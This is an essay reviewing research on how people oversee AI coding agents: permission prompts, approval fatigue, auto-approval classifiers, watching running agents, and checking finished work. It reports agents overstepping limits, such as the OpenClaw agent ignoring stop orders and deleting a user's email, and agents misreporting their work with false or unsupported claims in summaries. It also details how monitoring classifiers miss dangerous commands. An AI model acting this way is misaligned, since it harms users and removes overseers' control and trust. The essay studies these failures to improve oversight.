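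People outside the software industry may be more reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

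The group that set rules blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for people who had no rules and judged every action. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended.

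### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested how well permission prompts work when danger is rare. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

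Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Early in a session about 17% refused, but after 50 or more prompts about 5% did. Auto mode uses a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each action. It blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures by subtraction.

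| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 5% of the commands that got past the classifier. Blocking every command that the classifier flagged or a tester refused would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so people who reviewed commands as these testers did would add almost nothing to the classifier.

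The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to examine prompts less closely as more of them arrive. However, Anthropic does not state whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late. If the moment was not random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, and they might have been less likely to refuse even at the start.

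### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had nothing of their own to lose and might reasonably have assumed that the practice environment was disposable. A developer whose database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Other experiments found much higher refusal rates:

| Study and type of prompt | Unsafe requests per person | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved |
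|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command | 1 in a session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Yan, plain-language description of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

Unsafe requests were far rarer in Anthropic's experiment than in Yan's, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. Some of the approvals in Yan's study were also matters of taste. Yan counted buying $12 of travel insurance as going too far, but a traveller may be glad to have it. Taste matters less when a command is clearly dangerous, yet Anthropic's testers refused such commands less often.

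The 13.6% refusal rate is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers catch at work. Dangerous commands are probably rarer there than one in every session, which would lower the rate, while real stakes would raise it. But stakes would have to raise it a great deal to bring people near the classifier's 89%.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It built the classifier, published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and presents longer unattended runs as a selling point. It did not publish the commands used in the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were of a kind the classifier handles especially well.

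### How often the classifier blocks safe actions

Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the experiment. The 89% is hard to judge without one, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands and been useless.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier, which worked in two stages. A fast first stage leaned towards blocking actions, and a slower second stage rechecked whatever the first one flagged. The engineers tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

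| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. The first stage alone would stop nearly all five, but would also block about 85 safe actions. With both stages, the classifier would stop about four dangerous actions and block about four safe ones. About half of its blocks would be false alarms, but most of these would do little harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-alarm rate. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

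An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three coding agents maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and recorded what each product's automatic check did (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
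| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

The checks for Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. None of the three products showed a statistically significant ability to tell the two apart.

Most of the errors involved rules that the user had never stated. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and reran the checks on the same actions, the checks approved between 8% and 26% of those outside the limits and blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised ones. In 384 new runs with the limits stated from the start, the agents proposed no out-of-scope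 actions.

The false-alarm rates of 0.4% and 37% can both be correct because the researchers measured them on different work, and vague instructions about shared systems are harder to interpret than everyday coding requests. A team that often gives vague instructions should expect more errors than Anthropic reported.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

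Whether 97% is too high depends on how many of the actions are dangerous. Out of 1,000 prompts, a user with this rate refuses 30:

| Dangerous actions among 1,000 prompts | Approval rate if the user refused exactly those | Dangerous actions approved at a 97% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 0 to 5 |
| 30 | 97% | 0 to 30 |
| 100 | 90% | 70 to 100 |

Only the last row's approval rate proves that the reviewer approved dangerous actions, because she refused 30 actions and 100 were dangerous. In the first row, she may have refused all five dangerous actions and 25 harmless ones that she wanted done differently, or she may have refused 30 harmless actions and approved all five dangerous ones.

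The first row is probably closest to ordinary coding. Trębacz and colleagues report that an automatic reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of the actions that Codex submits to it. This is a higher approval rate than that of Claude Code's users, which suggests that a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The comparison is loose because the two products send different actions for review.

A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. Since then, users may have become less careful, but agents may also have made fewer bad requests, or the prompts may have covered different actions. The experiment with the dangerous command is much better evidence of careless approval, because the researchers knew which prompt users should have refused.

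Rejected plans are also hard to interpret. Suppose ten of 100 plans contain a fault and a user rejects 39. At least 29 of the rejected plans were sound, and the user may have approved all ten faulty ones. A developer might reject a workable plan because it adds a new software library and she prefers one she knows. People have more such preferences about how to approach a task than about whether to run a routine command.

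### What developers report about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could give more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

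Most respondents said they adjusted their attention to the risk. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds did so when a request was unexpected. They may not stay this careful through a long run of routine prompts, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The survey also relied on volunteers describing their own behavior, and people who care about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

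Time pressure, like boredom, can lead people to approve steps carelessly. One interviewee said he often approved requests without much thought because he was rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Software that learns from a user's past approvals could therefore treat those she gave when tired or rushed as standing permission.

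A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. He could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. If a user clicks "deny" when an agent requests access to a password file, the agent can't tell from the click alone whether it should find a way to work without the password or not attempt anything that needs one.

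### Letting an automatic check decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version of Claude Code extended the default to every plan. OpenAI had introduced a similar option for Codex in April. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration, based on OpenAI's own use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval, but only three did with automatic review.

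One argument for the change is that some users were already running the agent in bypass mode, where nothing checks its actions, so even an imperfect classifier helps. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the change, but users had chosen their own mode, and the comparison leaves out every session that was not flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 1,000 manual and 3,000 automatic ones were flagged. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72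 of the flagged automatic ones would contain such an action, so auto mode would look safer despite having nine more harmful sessions. Anthropic did not report how often each kind of session was flagged.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people cannot safely approve an agent's actions every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects the user even when nobody notices a bad action.

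Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who check every action thoroughly. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If she saw the command first, she would know whether she had agreed to it, but in auto mode it runs before she sees it.

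When the classifier doesn't block an action, users could also start to take that as evidence that the action is safe, much as the medical students seem to have done when their prescribing software raised no alert. Anthropic's experiment could not detect this effect because the testers and the classifier evaluated the commands separately. To measure it, researchers would need to have people work with the classifier on and then present them with an action it had wrongly allowed.

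Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Fewer routine prompts might leave users more attention for those changes, but Yan's experiment offers little support for this. In one group, a model screened the agent's 18 actions and sent ten to participants for approval, including all seven that went beyond the task and should have been refused. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who judged every action. Ten and 18 prompts are both few by a developer's standards, so cutting hundreds of prompts might still help.

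## Letting the agent run and watching it

A user who turns on auto-approve can still supervise the agent by watching its log and stopping it only if something looks wrong.

A person watching an agent has more errors to catch on a long run. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat gives the example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right. If its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without one.

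### Why more automation can make failures worse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers of industrial plants automate the work they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over can demand more skill than routine operation, but operators who seldom run the plant by hand get little practice. To take over, they also need to know what the plant has been doing, and people are bad at watching closely for long periods when almost nothing happens.

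Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. People made navigation decisions for car journeys with help from a computer program. After the program failed, those who had used it in fully automatic mode were slower to decide for themselves. They had taken in the information on the screen but understood less of what it meant. The problem was smaller when people had kept a share of the decision. Endsley calls knowing what is going on in a system "situation awareness".

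Later researchers compared systems by their degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. They distinguished four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a system with a low degree of automation might draw attention to an abnormal symptom. One with a high degree might also diagnose the illness, choose the drug and run the pump that delivers it.

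In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance, but people had less situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues named this trade-off the lumberjack effect because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall, as they explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

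The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated rank with performance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. The benefit was therefore more consistent than the harm, and some experiments found no harm. Harm seemed most likely once the automation helped to choose actions rather than only analysing information. Agents go well beyond this because they choose actions and carry them out.

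In the breakdowns the researchers analysed, the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. An agent often keeps working after a mistake, so its user has to notice the failure before she can recover from it.

### The objection from a nuclear control room

Few of the 18 experiments tested experienced operators doing realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether data from such experiments could guide the design of complex workplaces. They reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

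Jamieson and Skraaning compared manual operation with three degrees of automation in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Expert operators ran test procedures on the equipment that relieves excess pressure. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse, and they scored higher on a measure of situation awareness. The researchers concluded that the idea of a trade-off, in which more automation helps with routine work but makes failures harder to handle, had little to offer designers of complex systems.

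In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the computer system. An aid that is working may well help a crew deal with faulty equipment. A test of the trade-off would require the aid itself to become unavailable or recommend a wrong step. The study also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. Its situation awareness questions were about which readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators' ratings of how far automation had taken them out of the loop did fit the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues said the question was still open for real workplaces.

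Agent users can face both kinds of failure. If an airline's website crashes while an agent is booking a flight, the agent still works and may help the user recover, much as the computer system may have helped the nuclear crews. If the agent books the wrong date, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear study offers little evidence about that. The operators in that study were also trained professionals who knew the plant. Many agent users could not take over the work, so the loss after a failure may be greater for them.

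### How supervision changes with experience

The clearest data on how people supervise running agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. It defined a turn as the agent's work from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
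|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from nearly 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the table as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve actions beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may be using their attention better, especially since people who face dozens of approval prompts seldom refuse even a dangerous command.

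The figures also fit growing over-reliance. Experienced users may have stopped checking actions because earlier ones turned out well. Someone who would once have refused an action at a prompt now has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if she catches fewer errors overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the rise is, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

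A simple calculation shows what it would take for the change of method to explain the whole rise. Suppose everyone interrupts a share *a* of turns under auto-approve and a share *m* of other turns, whatever their experience, and that sessions of both kinds have equally many turns. Then:

- newer users: 0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%
- experienced users: 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

The solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. If users interrupt auto-approved turns much less often than 21% of the time, something else must have contributed, such as harder tasks. Anthropic accepts that experienced users may take on harder work that needs more human input.

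Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

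### What would separate the two readings

An interruption rate does not show how many errors a user misses. In this invented example, each user has 1,000 turns:

| User | Turns that go wrong | Interruptions | Errors caught by interrupting | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50% |
| Experienced, watching well | 100 | 90 | 70 | 70% |
| Experienced, with harder tasks | 280 | 90 | 70 | 25% |

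The two experienced users interrupt equally often and catch the same number of errors, but one misses 30 and the other misses 210. The table leaves out any errors the new user might also catch at permission prompts.

Researchers could test this most directly by planting harmless errors in auto-approved runs and comparing how many of the errors new and experienced users notice. They would need to give both groups equally hard tasks and record how soon each user stepped in. If experienced users caught more errors, or caught them sooner, that would support Anthropic's reading. If they interrupted often but missed more errors than new users did, over-reliance would be the better explanation.

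Researchers should also follow the same people over time. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before its publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start. Someone who disliked supervising the agent, or lost work because of it, may have stopped using it long before session 750.

At Anthropic, however, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Employees probably stepped in less at least partly because the agent had improved. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so it could have counted a task as a success when both it and the employee had missed a mistake.

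Default settings also complicate the comparison. During the study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed its settings, so some of the rise in auto-approve may reflect people discovering an option they had already wanted. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, and many new users since then have started without first approving actions one by one. If approving each action teaches people what to look for, these users may be worse than the experienced ones in the study at letting the agent run and stepping in only when needed.

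### What people do while an agent works

Usage data cannot show whether anyone is looking at the screen. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company, including engineers, designers and researchers, to describe their most recent waits. These ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes.

Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. But 11 also reported switching to other work while they waited, and seven reported using their phone or social media. They could not tell whether a run would take seconds or an hour, so they did not know whether it was worth starting something else. One said opening Twitter was the worst choice because it took more time than intended.

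Watching sometimes worked. One interviewee saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most interviewees found the record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and one without a technical background said, "I basically trust it". Another often failed to notice that a run had finished, even while watching for it. Intending to supervise an agent is therefore a poor predictor of how well someone does it.

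People who left the page still had to keep track of the task, because the agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. A participant in a later test said they had to keep checking on the agent while doing something else, so that "your vigilance is everywhere".

### A side panel that shows the agent's choices

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's own chat. It has a second chat where the user can ask about the run or draft her next instruction without affecting the work. Below that, it lists two kinds of short suggestion, which open into cards:

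- **Decision cards** name a choice the agent has made that the user's request did not settle, such as the formula for working out how many dishes a party needs.
- **Explore cards** suggest something the user has not yet considered, such as recording guests' allergies.

A separate language model writes the cards from the agent's reasoning, code and other output while the run continues. The user can ignore them, and nothing reaches the main agent unless she sends it.

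Sixteen people tested the panel. Eight made short videos and eight built small web tools, and everyone did one task with Sidecar and one without. The researchers asked them to behave as they normally would during waits.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
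| Feeling of fragmented attention (1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Involvement in what the AI was doing (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people noticed unwanted choices while the agent was still working. One realised from Sidecar's cards what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

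But the median rating for mental demand doubled. Some of this effort was useful thought about the task, but participants also had to work out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. Suggestions about work several steps ahead were especially tiring. A designer with no coding background had no use for cards about an algorithm, since she had deliberately left such details to the agent. She wanted to know instead where the agent had got the spacing and the font.

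Pu and colleagues did not plant errors, so their test cannot show whether Sidecar raised the detection rate. Staying on the tab also does not prove that someone is paying attention. One participant kept the agent on screen while using a phone, and the figures for other tabs exclude time spent in other programs. Participants were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and five said novelty had affected their engagement. The test compared the whole panel with no panel, so the second chat may have kept people on the page as much as the cards did.

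Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. That would be fine if the cards covered every important choice, but if they left one out, a user might assume there was nothing else to review. Other displays of an agent's choices carry the same risk.

### An agent that deleted a researcher's email

Noticing an error is not enough if the user cannot stop the agent. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw is open-source, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

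Yue had used the agent for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant email. She said it had gained her trust there, according to Landymore in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. She then asked it to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long run reaches the limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she explained that the instruction to wait was lost as a result. The agent began deleting email. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old messages from other accounts, so without the instruction it may have treated this inbox the same way.

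Willison (2026) describes the screenshot she posted of what happened next:

- At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing.
- At 6:01, she told it not to do that.
- At 6:02, she told it to stop.
- At 6:03, she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes. The agent later wrote that it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

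### What over-reliance explains in this case

Yue called it a "rookie mistake." Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes replies in which she said she had become overconfident after the weeks of success. Over-reliance explains why she gave the agent the power to delete important email. The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she could not have discovered this failure there even after a year of perfect results. A trial on a copy of the large inbox might have exposed it.

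She had told the agent to wait, and had already removed all the instructions she could find that encouraged it to be proactive. But telling it to wait could work only if the model retained and followed that instruction. A permission prompt built into the software would have held back each deletion until she answered, whether or not the model still had her instruction.

The deletions continued after 6:01 because the agent did not follow Yue's clear order and she had no stop control that worked from her phone. Over-reliance does not explain this part of the damage, since she had noticed the problem while the agent was still working. A complacent user might have discovered the loss hours later. Shutting down the program ends the run regardless of how the model interprets a typed message.

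Supervision by exception works only if the user is watching, recognises the error and can stop the agent before it does serious harm. If she has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, given that she succeeded at the earlier ones, she prevents the harm only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Sidecar might make a user more likely to be watching and to recognise the error, but it would not have helped Yue stop the agent. Letting the agent read email but not delete it would have protected her even if she had failed at all three steps.

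Calling the whole incident over-reliance would also put all the responsibility on the user. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford responds to the case by asking for rigorous testing of agents by developers and for audits that establish what went wrong and who is responsible. Such an audit could show why the agent did not act on Yue's messages, which her explanation of the lost instruction leaves unclear.

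Other people who used OpenClaw that spring also described supervision as a weak point. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about first-hand experience of OpenClaw. They recorded what mattered to each writer, such as control or dependability, and whether the writer had got it. Writers who described what the agent delivered had usually got what mattered to them, but those who described supervising it mostly had not. A language model coded the posts, and people may be more likely to write about supervision when it has gone badly.

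## Judging the finished work

When an agent has finished, the user can compare the result with what she asked for. She no longer has to predict what the agent will do or keep up with it while it works. But the result can still contain a silent defect, an error that the available automatic checks do not reveal.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find such defects. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect in two. In the other two, it failed visibly, with a comment that pointed out the problem.

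Participants' code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They readily noticed the visible failures. The silent defects were much harder. The researchers had usable outcomes for 71 tasks with a silent defect, and traced how far each participant got:

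- in 65, the participant did some checking beyond the required checks;
- in 40, this included a check on a risk specific to the task;
- in 35, the check produced evidence of the defect;
- in 30, the participant recognised the defect.

Participants fixed 26 of those 30 defects. They fixed two more by another route, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly, which makes 28 in all, or 39%. The other 43 cases ended as follows:

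| What the participant did | Unfixed cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 28 of these 43 cases, participants had made an extra check that could not have exposed the defect. Only six had made no extra check. Counting how often people check would therefore have given far too favourable a picture.

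The experiment had no group that wrote the code without an agent, so it cannot show whether participants would have done better alone.

### Why a general check finds nothing

In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges. Approved charges counted towards the total, refunds reduced it, and cancelled charges made no difference. The faulty code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges. The invented amounts below show which tests would reveal this error.

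| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Approved charge of £40, cancelled charge of £25 | £40 | £40 |
| Approved charge of £40, refund of £40 | £0 | £40 |

A participant who reruns the example supplied with the task, or tries a few ordinary charges, gets the right answer every time. Even a sensible test of cancelled charges doesn't expose the fault. Only a test with a refund does, and she then has to realise that the total should be zero. Running more tests without refunds would make her more confident without exposing the fault.

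Many participants asked the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for. This leaves the agent to decide which risks matter, and it may have overlooked the relevant one when it wrote the code.

The billing defect was the easiest of the six to find, and nine of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed the defect in a task that combined overlapping class times, where the code wrongly merged two classes if one ended exactly as the next began. People may have tested refunds because they are a separate kind of entry, but they had to think of back-to-back classes themselves. Because the fix rates varied so widely, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

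### Confidence is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 79% of the cases where a silent defect remained, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, because it was only slightly higher on average when they had (4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second).

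Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because those who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more. So a user may learn more by asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than "Am I sure?"

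Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. They probably spent some of the extra time making the repair, so the difference does not prove that another five minutes would have helped those who missed the defect. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

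### Skill helped, but experience with agents did not

Participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. These percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The results fit the prediction that people who could do a task themselves would catch more errors but still miss some.

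In a study of 36 people, those who had used agents more were no better at fixing defects. A study that small could miss a modest benefit, but experience might not help, because users can't learn from silent defects they never discover.

Participants in this experiment did get that feedback after the first round, when the researchers showed them how their three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks concerned a relevant risk, and they recognised the defect more often.

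Practice may explain part of the improvement. The feedback also revealed that the tasks contained hidden faults, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Someone using an agent at work rarely gets such a clear warning. The feedback did not make participants' confidence a better guide to whether they had succeeded.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

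Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly made participants more vigilant and that a single success was enough to undo this. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they completed one correct task in between.

The evidence is only suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

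The size of the drop is another reason for caution. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their vigilance had only faded, the rate should have returned to roughly 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance or differences between the six people and the rest may account for much of the gap.

### When passing tests are good evidence

Professional developers also look for ways to avoid reading everything an agent writes. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a record of the work, relied on test results, summaries and spot checks, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same technology company as the researchers, so these habits may be more common there than elsewhere.

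One developer reviewed test results because that was easier than reading the code. Another thought he could ignore the code entirely if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure those tests captured what the product's designers wanted.

Passing tests is strong evidence that code is correct when the tests cover every requirement and someone has worked out the expected results independently of the code. It is weaker evidence when the agent writes both the code and the tests. For example, an agent that wrongly believes refunds don't count towards a total could write code that leaves them out and a test that expects the same wrong total, so the code would pass.

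Even carefully strengthened tests can misjudge an agent's work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. Of the 30 changes that passed both a standard set of tests and a stricter one, closer inspection found that three were still wrong, because no test used the input that would have exposed the fault. The stricter tests also failed seven acceptable changes for lacking details, such as a particular name, that the task never specified.

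Reviewing the tests instead of the code helps only if people can tell good tests from bad ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result. Participants recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall, and vague ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

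In this experiment, an assertion was incorrect if it would reject some correct results. A developer might discover such a mistake when good code failed the test. A test that lets bad code through is more dangerous, because nothing fails. Participants also rated how completely each correct assertion described what the code should do. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect.

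### When a summary is good evidence

Agents usually finish with a summary of what they changed. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he could "easily eyeball it" and see that the agent had done the right thing. Two studies give very different impressions of how reliable these summaries are.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). In 1.7%, the agent's description was clearly at odds with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a smaller set that people classified by hand, the most common problem was that the agent claimed a change it had not made. The researchers detected mismatches with a simple automatic score based on features such as the description's length and the types of file it mentioned.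 The score caught only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rate is probably higher.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. This does not mean that 37% of all claims were wrong, because a typical report contained several claims and an unsupported claim may still be true.

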